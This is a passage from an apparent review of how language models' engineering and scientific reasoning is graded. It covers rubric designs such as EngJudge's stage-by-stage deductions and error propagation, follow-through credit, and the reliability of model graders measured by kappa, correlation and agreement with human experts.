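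Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use one rubric for any kind of reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, their grader, sees the question, the reply and the correct answer, and it rates four dimensions from 1 to 5. Faithfulness means that the reasoning is consistent and makes no unjustified leaps. (It does not mean that the text reflects the model's internal computation, which is the more common use of the word.) Coherence is how smoothly the steps follow one another. Utility is whether each step is correct and helps to solve the problem, and factuality is whether the claims are true and grounded in the question. If $s_d$ is the rating on dimension $d$, the reasoning score is

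$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{d=1}^{4}\frac{s_d-1}{4}$$

Suppose a grader treats the reactor reply's confusion of tank and pipe as only a factual error, and gives the reply 1 for factuality and 5 for everything else. The reply would score 0.75, which is high for a design based on the wrong type of reactor.

Equal weights also put three-quarters of the score on what is nearly a single quality, because faithfulness, coherence and utility have correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 with one another. Factuality, which is much more independent, gets the remaining quarter.

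The score is "filtered" because it counts only replies in which the model is most confident. Pathak and colleagues sample 16 replies to each problem and estimate the model's confidence in each one by averaging the probabilities of the least likely 10% of the reply's tokens. They then average the reasoning scores over a sample from the most confident tenth of the replies. The idea is that many systems choose the reply in which the model is most confident, so the quality of those replies matters most.

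Nine small open models answered mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy, 73.5%, but came seventh on the filtered score, which covers only the most confident tenth of replies. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was eighth in accuracy and second on the filtered score. These shifts depend partly on the cutoff. If the score covers the most confident half of replies, the small DeepSeek model drops to sixth and Phi-4-Reasoning climbs from sixth to second. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident replies often contain a correct solution followed by pointless repetition, which the rubric penalizes heavily.

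### Grading real course assignments

Some researchers have used the rubrics instructors already had for their courses. For *WIP: Low Effort, High Grades?*, a 2026 work-in-progress paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, Chen, Eggl and colleagues gave six models 24 assignments from three undergraduate courses. They imitated a student who wants a good grade for little effort, pasting in each question as text or a screenshot and submitting whatever the model returned.

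Grading varied by question type. Software marked four multiple-choice questions and four programming tasks. Two graduate students marked four long algorithm-design answers with a predefined rubric and resolved any disagreements together. A teaching assistant graded the remaining 12 answers, which were short explanations of concepts in numerical methods, alongside regular student work without knowing which came from a model. Chen and colleagues do not print the rubric, so readers cannot tell how it divided the points or whether it credited alternative algorithms.

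GPT-5-Thinking came first with 98.5% and GPT-4o last with 93.1%. Every model got full marks for programming and averaged above 96% on algorithm design. The short conceptual answers were the hardest, with scores from 86.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 96.7% for GPT-5-Thinking. Typical faults were wrong mathematical reasoning, incomplete explanations and misuse of methods the course had not taught.

Weights affect the scores even in this simple design. The overall scores appear to count the three courses equally, so the 12 conceptual questions make up half of the questions but only a third of the score. If each question counted equally, Claude Sonnet 4 would fall from 94.6% to about 93%. The study has only 24 questions, all from computing-heavy courses, so it is weak evidence about engineering more broadly, but it suggests that ordinary course grading does little to distinguish strong models.

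### Vague criteria and narrow ones

A vague criterion leaves room for the grader's taste. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) classifies a criterion as subjective if it relies on evaluative terms without tying them to anything objective. The coherence scale of Pathak and colleagues does this, requiring "perfect flow" for a 5 and allowing minor awkward transitions for a 4. Their rubric also clearly rewards tidiness. When finding the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132, one model first got 4, reached a contradiction, corrected the answer to 12 and then checked it by other methods. It scored 2 on all four dimensions, even though its final answer was right and an engineer reviewing a calculation might welcome the checks.

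Narrow criteria have the opposite fault of losing points for solutions that the rubric's author did not foresee. If a reply gives (2.50 − 0.50)/0.0200 = 100 L on one line, without stating that 2.00 moles react, a strict grader could withhold two points under the reactor rubric. Accepting "an equivalent expression" fixes this but gives some discretion back to the grader.

A more serious case is an EngiBench task that asks for the largest number of weather stations that can share data within eight minutes. Its rubric reserves five of the ten points for domain-specific reasoning in mixed-integer programming, an optimization technique. A reply that used a simple inequality got none of the five. That reply was also flawed because it ignored the required probability of successful transmission, but a sound solution by another method would risk losing the same points.

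Trying a rubric on several different solutions before using it can reveal such faults. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for spreadsheet tasks. Suppose the task is to add a column of totals, and one model enters formulas while another pastes in fixed numbers, which will be wrong once the data changes. If both get full marks, the rubric lacks a criterion. A criterion that rejects sound work is too narrow. The system revises the rubric accordingly and grades the attempts again.

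The resulting rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task alone, and they failed none of the 190 spreadsheets that the benchmark's own checker accepted. Most of this gain probably comes from better initial rubrics, written with access to the reference solution, because revisions based on a single attempt did not change the grading. Comparing attempts from three model families led to 20 revisions that the single attempt had not. AI reviewers examined 19 of these and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. Some of the harmful revisions made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. The reviewers also found 11 tasks where the reference solution itself was wrong.

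For open-ended design problems, no collection of attempts will cover every good answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that errors tend to follow fewer patterns than valid solutions do, so it can be easier to write criteria for what a reply must not do. For a drone delivery system, for example, an engineer can quickly list some unacceptable designs, such as a drone that cannot lift its payload or has too little battery to fly home.

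## Deducting points stage by stage and passing errors on

EngJudge, a grading method from June 2026, starts every stage of a solution at 10 points and deducts points for each fault, whereas the rubrics described so far mostly add points for what a reply gets right. A low score in one stage then reduces the scores of the stages that depend on it. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* introduced the method together with EngVQA, a set of 696 diagram problems: 236 in thermodynamics, 171 in dynamics, 100 in mechanics of materials, 96 in heat and mass transfer and 93 in fluid mechanics.

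### Scoring one stage

The model has to write its solution in eight tagged stages, in this order:

1. Problem characterization: the type of problem and what to find.
2. Assumptions, each with a short justification.
3. Visual interpretation: dimensions, boundary conditions and material properties from the diagram.
4. Equation selection: the governing equations and why they apply.
5. Logical reasoning: the route from the equations to the result.
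6. Algebraic accuracy: the derivation, substitutions and arithmetic.
7. Physical interpretation: what the result means and whether its size is plausible.
8. Final answer, with units.

A program splits the reply at the tags and sends each stage to a model grader in a separate call. The main grader is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its prompt contains the problem, the text of that one stage, the reference solution and a table of typical faults. The grader deducts 2 points for a minor fault such as a small rounding difference, 4 for a moderate one such as a unit conversion error, 7 for a major one such as wrong boundary conditions, and 10 for a critical one such as an equation whose dimensions do not agree. If $p_i$ is the deduction for fault $i$, the stage's own score is

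$$Y_t = \max\Big(0,\; 10 - \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

Some faults also cap the stage's score, at 2 for inconsistent dimensions and at 4 for an invalid physical model or invalid boundary conditions. For a wrong governing equation, the paper gives a score of 0 in one place and a cap of 3 in another. Judging by the prompts, the score of 0 seems to apply in the equation stage and the cap of 3 in the stages before it.

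In the final-answer stage, an answer within 5% of the reference loses no points. An answer that is off by 5% to 10% loses 4 points, one with a larger error loses 7, and one with the wrong order of magnitude loses 10.

At least one of the worked grading examples in the prompts is wrong. It gives watt-metres as the unit for a heat flow calculated from conductivity, area, temperature difference and length, and so treats an answer in watts, the correct unit, as dimensionally inconsistent.

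### How a fault reaches later stages

EngJudge then adjusts each stage's score using the stages it depends on, called its parents. If stage $t$ has $N_t$ parents, which make up the set $P(t)$, its propagated score is

$$S_t = \frac{Y_t}{10\,N_t}\sum_{p\in P(t)} S_p$$

The first stage has no parents, so it keeps its own score.

In a simplified chain of three stages, each stage depends only on the one before. Suppose the first stage, the assumptions, loses 4 of its 10 points and the next two are faultless. The plain average is (6 + 10 + 10)/3 = 8.67. With propagation, the second stage gets 10 × 0.6 = 6 and so does the third, for an average of 6.0. The same fault lowers the average by 1.33 points without propagation and by 4 points with it.

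EngJudge's actual graph penalizes errors less severely because some stages have several parents, and averaging over them reduces the effect of a fault in any one. Problem characterization and assumptions come first. Visual interpretation feeds into equation selection, and equation selection and logical reasoning both feed into algebraic accuracy, which leads to the final answer. The paper contradicts itself on whether physical interpretation also feeds into the final answer.

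The table below omits that disputed link and fills the gaps in this description with plausible guesses, such as that logical reasoning depends on equation selection. The assumptions again lose 4 points, and there are no other errors.

| Stage | Parents | Own score | Strict chain | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem characterization | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Assumptions | problem characterization | 6 | 6 | 6 |
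| Visual interpretation | problem characterization | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Equation selection | assumptions, visual interpretation | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Logical reasoning | equation selection | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Algebraic accuracy | equation selection, logical reasoning | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Physical interpretation | equation selection | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Final answer | algebraic accuracy | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | | 9.50 | 6.50 | 8.25 |

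The correct reading of the diagram halves the loss at equation selection. After that, every stage inherits the remaining loss in full.

The graph softened the penalty less on real replies than it does here. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7.19 without propagation, 5.03 with the paper's graph and 4.29 with a strict chain, so the graph kept about three-quarters of the chain's reduction. One likely reason is that Gemini averaged only 7.33 on the first stage, which affects all later stages. The model is told to write one or two sentences for that stage, but the grader can deduct 4 points if they omit an important given quantity.

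### Three checks on the whole solution

EngJudge averages the eight propagated scores and subtracts 2 points for each missing stage. Three more grading calls then read the complete solution. One checks coverage, meaning whether the reply answers everything the problem asked. Another looks for padding and repetition, and the last for physically impossible results. With $M$ missing stages, a coverage score $c$ and a verbosity score $v$ (both out of 10), the final score is

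$$S_{\text{final}} = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^{8} S_t - 2M\Big)(1-C)(1-V)\,0.9^{F}$$

$$C=\min\big(0.5,\ 0.1(10-c)\big),\qquad V=\min\big(0.5,\ 0.1(10-v)\big)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the solution fails the physical check and 0 otherwise.

These weights are hard to defend because they can penalize a wordy solution more than an impossible one, which an engineer would find much worse. Explaining a simple piece of algebra in a whole paragraph counts as a moderate verbosity fault, which takes 4 points off $v$ and therefore 40% off the final score. A negative absolute temperature takes off 10% and caps the final-answer stage, which is only one of eight, at 2.

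The coverage check also penalizes some omissions twice. A reply that leaves out one of the main quantities loses 7 points in the final-answer stage and then half of its total score.

### Where Gemini's points went

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. As a baseline, they had the same grader score all eight stages in a single call and averaged the results. Gemini fell from 8.00 under this baseline to 2.87 under EngJudge. The published figures make it possible to split the fall into steps:

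| Scoring method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One call, plain average | 8.00 | 5.75 |
| Separate calls, plain average | 7.19 | 5.18 |
| Separate calls with propagation | 5.03 | 3.48 |
| Full EngJudge | 2.87 | 1.67 |

Moving from a single grading call to separate calls with detailed lists of faults lowers Gemini's score by just 0.81 points, about a sixth of the total fall. Propagation, the missing-stage deduction and the final checks account for the rest. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* attributes the fall to the leniency of single-call graders, which tend to overlook errors in plausible text. But the first and last scores are on different scales, so the gap between them does not measure how much a single-call grader overrates a solution.

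The paper also reports what happens when one component at a time is missing:

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full EngJudge | 2.87 | 1.67 |
| Without propagation | 4.12 | 2.48 |
| Without the final checks | 4.75 | 2.35 |
| Without the missing-stage deduction | 2.96 | 2.01 |

The text accompanying these results calls propagation the primary source of the method's rigor, which is true for Qwen but not for Gemini. Removing propagation raises Qwen's score by 0.81, compared with 0.68 for removing the final checks. For Gemini, removing propagation adds 1.25 points and removing the final checks adds 1.88. Elsewhere the paper mainly credits the detailed rubrics, the caps and the final checks.

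The final checks remove about 40% of Gemini's score. The physical check can remove at most 10%, so most of the loss must come from the coverage and verbosity checks. The published results do not separate those two, so readers cannot tell how much of the loss reflects missing engineering rather than style.

Scores also depend heavily on the grader. Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same Gemini solutions a higher score than the other grader did in a single call (8.86 against 8.00), but a much lower one under EngJudge (0.95 against 2.87). Because EngJudge multiplies many numbers together, moderate differences between graders can become very large. Both graders still scored Gemini above Qwen3-VL-8B.

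The stage scores are more informative than the total if readers use the scores from before propagation. Algebraic accuracy was Gemini's weakest stage both before propagation (4.34) and after it (2.74), so the paper's conclusion that calculation is a bottleneck does not depend on the propagation rule. Physical interpretation fell from 7.51 to 4.53. A reader who saw only the second score might conclude that Gemini is bad at interpreting results, but most of the lost points came from errors in earlier stages.

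Grading each solution this way takes 11 calls. With the Gemini grader, this used about 54,700 input tokens and took 58 seconds per solution on average. At that rate, grading one trial on all 696 problems would take about 11 hours if the calls ran sequentially, and grading ten trials would take nearly five days. Running the calls in parallel would reduce the time but use the same number of tokens.

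### Should an early mistake count again?

Unlike EngJudge, many examiners give credit for correct work based on an earlier wrong result. British examiners call this follow-through or error carried forward. In the university exam studied in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), teaching assistants had instructions to recheck later calculations using the student's own wrong value, and they typically gave full credit if the method was right. *Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts* (2019) applied the same rule to related parts of physics problems to avoid penalizing one error several times.

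That is the main argument for follow-through, and it applies to EngJudge. Suppose the flows for the stirred-tank problem are given in a drawing, and a model misreads 2.50 as 2.80. It does everything else correctly and gets 115 L. The model loses 4 points in the visual stage for the misreading. The grader of the algebra stage is given only that stage and the reference solution, so it may well deduct 7 points for a wrong value of a key quantity. The model loses another 7 points because its final answer is 15% too high.

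With full follow-through, this reply would average 9.5. Under EngJudge's separate grading, it averages 7.75 before propagation, and propagating errors through the graph in the table above lowers the average to 6.64. A single misreading therefore loses the model points in three stages and lowers its score in every stage that depends on them.

The argument for withholding credit is that later steps can be carried out correctly and still describe the wrong system. In one EngVQA problem, a piston compresses a gas until it hits stops inside the cylinder. The model's solution left out the stops shown in the diagram and treated the whole compression as constant-pressure, so even correct arithmetic would give the work for a cylinder without stops.

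Propagation also deals well with the reply that mistakes the stirred tank for a pipe and still gets 100 L. If the grader faults only its governing equation, seven stages score 10 and one scores 0, for a plain average of 8.75. The reply with the misplaced decimal point loses 4 points for its arithmetic and all 10 for its answer, averaging 8.25. With propagation, the pipe reply drops to 3.75 and the other stays at 8.25. Most engineers would probably agree with that ranking, since a misplaced decimal point is much easier to correct than the wrong choice of reactor. The students in the paper's small validation study also preferred propagated scores to plain averages in two-thirds of cases.

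These examples suggest that the kind of mistake should decide whether later stages also lose points. Under marking guidance from the University of Glasgow, markers follow through after a minor error in arithmetic or transcription, but stop at a major error or one that significantly changes the solution of a later part. A school mathematics mark scheme from AQA (2014), an English exam board, also has both rules, with follow-through marks for correct working after a mistake and "dependent" marks that a student can earn only after earning an earlier one.

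Deciding which mistakes are minor is difficult. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes an electromagnetism answer in which a student made an incorrect substitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as a small numerical slip and gave 4 out of 5 with follow-through credit. The human marker gave 1 out of 5 because the substitution invalidated both the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it. Unless a rubric specifies which errors qualify for follow-through credit, the grader has to decide.

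### Other rules for inherited errors

Several automatic graders use rules between these positions or beyond them. *SVGFaith* (2026), which checks whether generated drawings match their descriptions, applies a softer discount. An earlier requirement with a score of $q$ between 0 and 1 multiplies everything that depends on it by $(1+q)/2$, and it counts only once, even if several paths lead from it to the same later requirement. A grading prompt in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (2025) is much stricter: the score is the share of steps before the first error. On the three-stage chain, where the assumptions score 6 and the rest is faultless, the rules give very different results:

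| Rule | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full follow-through | 8.67 |
| Softer discount (*SVGFaith*) | 7.33 |
| EngJudge's propagation | 6.00 |
| Credit only before the first error | 0 |

*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents a physics solution as a graph of formulas. Under the rule on its project page, a formula that matches the reference also earns credit for all the earlier formulas it depends on. This would help a reply that reaches 100 L in one line without stating how much A reacts, but it could also give a model credit for steps it never worked out.

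Follow-through is easy to automate when the solution is a computation. According to Numbas' *Adaptive marking*, this assessment software can use a student's earlier answer to recalculate the correct result for a later part of a question. EngTrace's templates already compute their solutions with code, so they could probably do something similar. For the misread flow, the program would recalculate the volume from 2.80, get 115 L and accept the model's answer.

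To grade free-form reasoning, the grader must first work out which steps depend on which. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models identify the earlier steps that each step relies on, then check the step against only those. They call a step that is itself wrong a native error, and a valid step built on a wrong one an accumulation error. Judging steps this way improved error identification in mathematics solutions by 6 to 16 percentage points. *RefGrader* (2025) uses a related procedure for competition proofs, in which the grader traces where each error is reused but can still give partial credit for correct steps.

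Labelling inherited errors separately seems better than building either rule into a single number, because the two kinds of score measure different things. A follow-through score measures how much of the work the model did competently, so it is the better guide to what the model needs to improve. A propagated score is closer to how much of the solution an engineer could use without redoing it. It is only a rough guide, though, and a propagated 6 does not mean that 60% of the solution is usable or that the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

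The choice also affects how consistent a model appears over repeated trials. If a model makes the 4-point mistake in its assumptions on one trial and no mistake on the next, its scores on the three-stage chain are 8.67 and 10 with follow-through, but 6 and 10 with propagation. Propagation makes the gap between the same two replies three times as large.

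## How reliable the graders are

Step scores, rubric scores and stage deductions all depend on the verdicts of a grader, which is usually a language model. How far to trust a grader depends on whether it gives the same verdict when it grades the same reply again, whether its verdicts match those of other graders, and whether they match those of experts. A grader can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest. For example, a program that passed every reply would give the same verdict every time and match any other program that did the same, but it would be useless to engineers because it would never catch an error.

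### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to compare two graders is to count how often they give the same verdict. When most replies pass, however, two careless graders will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose two graders judge the same 100 replies. They agree on 90% of them, passing 85 and failing 5. Of the other 10, each grader passes five that the other fails.

Each grader passes 90 replies in total. If both handed out their passes at random, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

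$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash review 51,583 criteria that GPT-5 had written for mathematics rubrics. Gemini judged 98.0% of them valid. Two of the researchers then reviewed 100 criteria and agreed with Gemini on 92%. If Gemini rejected two of those 100, in line with its overall rate, then kappa was at most 0.31, and the researchers rejected between six and ten. The 92% agreement is therefore weak evidence that Gemini can spot a bad criterion.

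### How a high correlation can hide a bias

For numerical scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If an expert gives four replies 2, 4, 6 and 8 points and a model grader gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is 1, the maximum, even though each of the grader's scores is two points higher than the expert's.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents software for rubric grading, reports a similar result. Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, and its ranking of them was close to the reference ranking, with a correlation of 0.81. But its scores were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Such leniency may leave a ranking of models intact, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how much of a model's reasoning is sound.

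The correlation between a grader and an expert also depends on which replies they score. If half of the replies are excellent and half are hopeless, nearly any grader will correlate well with the expert, even a grader that cannot tell a decent solution from a slightly flawed one.

### Grading the same reply again

Self-agreement is the easiest property to test because it requires no second grader and no experts. It matters for studies of consistency because a grader that gives different verdicts on identical replies makes a consistent model look inconsistent.

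A model that grades against a fixed rubric of yes/no criteria usually gives the same verdicts when it repeats the grading. Xie and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b grade ten solutions ten times each, and its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. In *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about software projects five times each. All five runs gave the same verdict on 99.2% of the criteria, and kappa between pairs of runs averaged 0.983.

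These similar-looking figures measure different things. The 98.3% is a plain agreement rate, while the 0.983 is a kappa, which is harder to achieve. Unanimity over five runs is also a stricter test than agreement between two. If the 98.3% is an average over pairs of runs, all five runs would agree on about 96% or 97% of criteria.

A third study found nearly the same level of consistency. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had a model explore a software project and write a rubric for each task. GPT-5.4 then graded 400 proposed code changes five times each against those rubrics. Its five verdicts were identical on 95.2% of the criteria. The standard deviation of a score over the five runs averaged 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.034 for scores between 0.4 and 0.6 but only 0.012 for scores of 0.8 or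 more, so a sample of mostly good replies will make a grader look more consistent than it is.

More reasoning did not make the grader more stable. When Gerek and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium, the share of criteria whose verdicts varied rose to 6.9%. The average score also changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 code changes. The experiment measured only stability, so the medium setting may still be more accurate, but scores from the two settings are not interchangeable.

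Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between regradings with one rubric. The researchers generated three new rubrics for each of 100 tasks, and the standard deviation between rubrics was 0.081. The score of the same code change differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another. Much of this variation cancelled out over many tasks. With each of the three sets of rubrics, a change that passed the project's tests had a 0.818 to 0.842 chance of outscoring one that failed them. For a single problem, though, the score could have differed much more than a grader's agreement with itself under one rubric suggests.

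Rating scales can be less stable than yes/no criteria. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models rate news summaries from 1 to 5. Their measure of disagreement between runs was close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 with random sampling turned off, but 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna.

### One model grader against another

Two model graders usually agree with each other less than either agrees with itself. In *SWE Atlas*, three graders (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) judged the same replies on a total of 1,306 criteria. The kappas for the three pairs were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.84.

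Rao and Callison-Burch found much lower agreement on reports written by AI research assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 criteria to the work of three systems. They agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Gemini was the more lenient grader, but by different amounts for different systems:

| System graded | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
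|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Both graders ranked the systems in the same order, but the gaps between the systems' scores depended on the grader. OpenAI's system led Grok's by 0.04 when Claude graded and by 0.15 when Gemini did. Gemini DeepResearch's lead over OpenAI's system was statistically significant only when Claude graded. Subtracting a constant from the more lenient grader's scores would not remove these differences. Gemini 3 Flash graded OpenAI's system more generously than Google's own, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

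The two graders disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those that asked for a list of items or for depth. An engineering rubric also mixes criteria that leave little to dispute, such as "reports a volume of 100 L", with more debatable ones, such as "justifies the trade-off between cost and safety".

Graders are also likely to agree less when one criterion combines several judgments. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes grading research plans with criteria drawn from published papers. A plan meets a criterion only if the relevant part violates none of seven general guidelines, such as justifying its rationale well and being efficient in cost and effort, so two graders who differ over one guideline can give opposite verdicts. Agreement is also of little value if the criteria are wrong, and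 machine-learning experts approved only 84% of these rubrics.

### Model graders against people

Agreement with experts is the most important of the three properties and takes the most work to measure. Xie and colleagues compared the verdicts of gpt-oss-20b with those of two of the researchers on 100 mathematics solutions with 664 criteria. The verdicts agreed 89.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, but the model and the researchers agreed only 80.7% of the time about which step of the solution a criterion referred to. A grader can therefore be fairly reliable about whether a solution contains an error but less reliable about where it is.

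Raghavendra and colleagues collected 200 human verdicts on coding tasks and measured how well three models agreed with them. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which they chose as their grader. The sample is too small to separate the top two with confidence. If about half of the criteria were met, the 95% confidence interval around 0.84 would run from about 0.76 to 0.92. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 also wrote the graded replies, so each graded some of its own work.

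Rao and Callison-Burch tested a grader on university chemistry, which is closer to engineering coursework. They had Gemini 3 Flash apply yes/no criteria to students' long written answers, which human graders had already marked. It matched the human verdict on 78.0% of 819 decisions. With five graded examples in its prompt, it matched on 80.7%. The examples brought 54 more decisions into line with the human verdict, but 32 that had matched no longer did. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this grading task matched on 86.8%.

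| Comparison | Material | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, one grader with two researchers | Mathematics | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, three graders with people | Coding tasks | not given | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, three graders with one another | Coding tasks | not given | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, one grader with course graders | Chemistry answers | 78.0% to 80.7% | not given |
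| Rao and Callison-Burch, two graders with each other | Research reports | 78.5% | 0.53 |

The graders in this table can't be ranked against each other, because both the criteria and the people applying them differ. Three experts had reviewed the coding criteria, and the researchers dropped any that at least two of the experts marked as invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous. This removed many of the cases on which graders would disagree. Researchers who check their own system also know what each criterion was meant to test, while a teaching assistant marking many exams may apply a criterion more loosely.

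The share of sound replies also affects kappa, even when the grader's ability stays the same. A grader's sensitivity is the share of sound replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unsound replies that it fails. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. If half of the replies are sound, its agreement with the correct verdicts is 87.5% and kappa is 0.75. If 97% are sound, which is about the final-answer score of the best models on EngTrace, agreement rises to 94.6% but kappa falls to 0.44. Evaluators should therefore publish the full table of joint verdicts so that readers can compute all of these figures.

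Averaging over many replies can hide disagreement between graders on single replies. *EngiBench* reports scores for its open-ended tasks from model graders alone, from human graders alone, and from model graders with human corrections. For each of the 16 models, the averages from model graders alone and human graders alone differ by at most 0.35 points on the 10-point scale. But each average covers 43 tasks, so if the two methods typically differed by 2 points on a single reply, in random directions, their averages would still typically differ by only about 0.3 points. The comparison supports using model graders for a model's overall score, but it does not establish that they grade any one solution as an engineer would.

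Grading solutions that are known to be correct is a check that takes less work. Gerek and colleagues did this with 500 code changes that software projects had adopted. The changes averaged 0.814. Only 59 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. A change could lose points because a criterion was unnecessary, the change had a real weakness or the grader made a mistake, and the check doesn't show which. Developers of engineering benchmarks could do the same with the reference solutions they already have. If the grader also sees the reference solution, a correct solution that uses a different method would be a better test.

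### EngJudge's human study

*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* reports a correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge's scores and human scores, but the procedure in its appendix gives reason to doubt that the agreement is so exceptionally good.

Nine undergraduate and graduate students each reviewed four problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved. For each stage of a solution, they first marked the work as correct or incorrect without seeing EngJudge's evaluation. They then saw the reference solution, EngJudge's score and the reasons for its deductions, and rated the score as much too low, slightly too low, about right, slightly too high or much too high.

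The students judged whether EngJudge's scores were too high, too low or about right, but didn't give scores of their own. The researchers constructed the human scores by taking EngJudge's score and adding 2 points for "much too low", 1 for "slightly too low", 0 for "about right", and so on down to minus 2, keeping the result between 0 and 10. If a student thought that a stage with 9 points deserved 2, the researchers recorded the human score as 7. They then correlated these human scores with the EngJudge scores they were built from.

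This procedure makes a high correlation almost unavoidable. If EngJudge's scores were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the students clicked one of the five options at random, the correlation would still be about 0.92. The average difference between the two sets of scores, 0.67 points, is slightly more informative, because random clicking would give about 1.05. But the method can't record a difference larger than 2, so it can't reveal serious disagreement.

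Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, is also a risk. A student who is unsure about a stage may well accept a score of 6 if it comes with a plausible explanation. The same concern applies to *EngiBench*, whose annotators adjusted scores that model graders had assigned.

The most useful published figure is probably the share of scores that the students rated "about right", which was 192 of 393, or 48.9%. They wanted to change the rest even after reading the justification. They disagreed most with the verbosity check, by an average of 0.94 points, compared with 0.36 for coverage and 0.39 for physical plausibility. That is a concern because the verbosity check can remove up to half of a solution's final score.

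The students' first, unseen marks would have been a much better test. There were up to 285 of them, enough to estimate how often EngJudge deducts points from work that a student considers correct. The paper does not report any results from these marks, so its evidence is compatible with EngJudge being either a good grader or a mediocre one. The large drop in scores when a different model served as the grader is a reason for caution.

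### Clearer rubrics and agreement with experts

Han and Kim tested whether clarifying the rubric, the obvious remedy when graders disagree, also brings model graders' scores closer to people's. They used news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues that people had already rated.

Their procedure needs no human labels. Five model graders from three companies judged each clause of a rubric separately, and a program picked the clauses they disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, using the graders' own explanations and, where available, examples of clear passes and failures. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests before running the evaluation.

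On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two graders. Rewriting the control clauses had little effect. But the graders' agreement with the experts, measured by rank correlation, did not improve. It changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any real gain was small. On the medical conversations and dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set.

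One explanation is that the graders interpreted each clause in the same way as each other, but differently from the experts. Suppose a rubric for the reactor problem asks whether the reply "checks that the result is plausible", and an editor changes this to "states whether the volume is a reasonable size". Model graders would then agree almost perfectly, because they only have to look for a sentence that says this. An engineer who wanted the reply to compare 100 L with the flow through the tank would fail many replies that the graders passed.

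None of the three datasets involves engineering, and an expert who rewrote the clauses might have improved both kinds of agreement. The result still weakens a common argument for panels of model graders. Averaging several graders reduces their individual errors but cannot remove an error they share, and high agreement within the panel does not prove that there is no shared error.

### Missing a flawed derivation

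Step grading depends on noticing faulty reasoning, which is harder for model graders than checking an answer. On 300 closed problems in *EngiBench*, GPT-4.1 judged 98.67% of final answers correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98.33%. Both had a reference answer and mostly had to decide whether two results matched.

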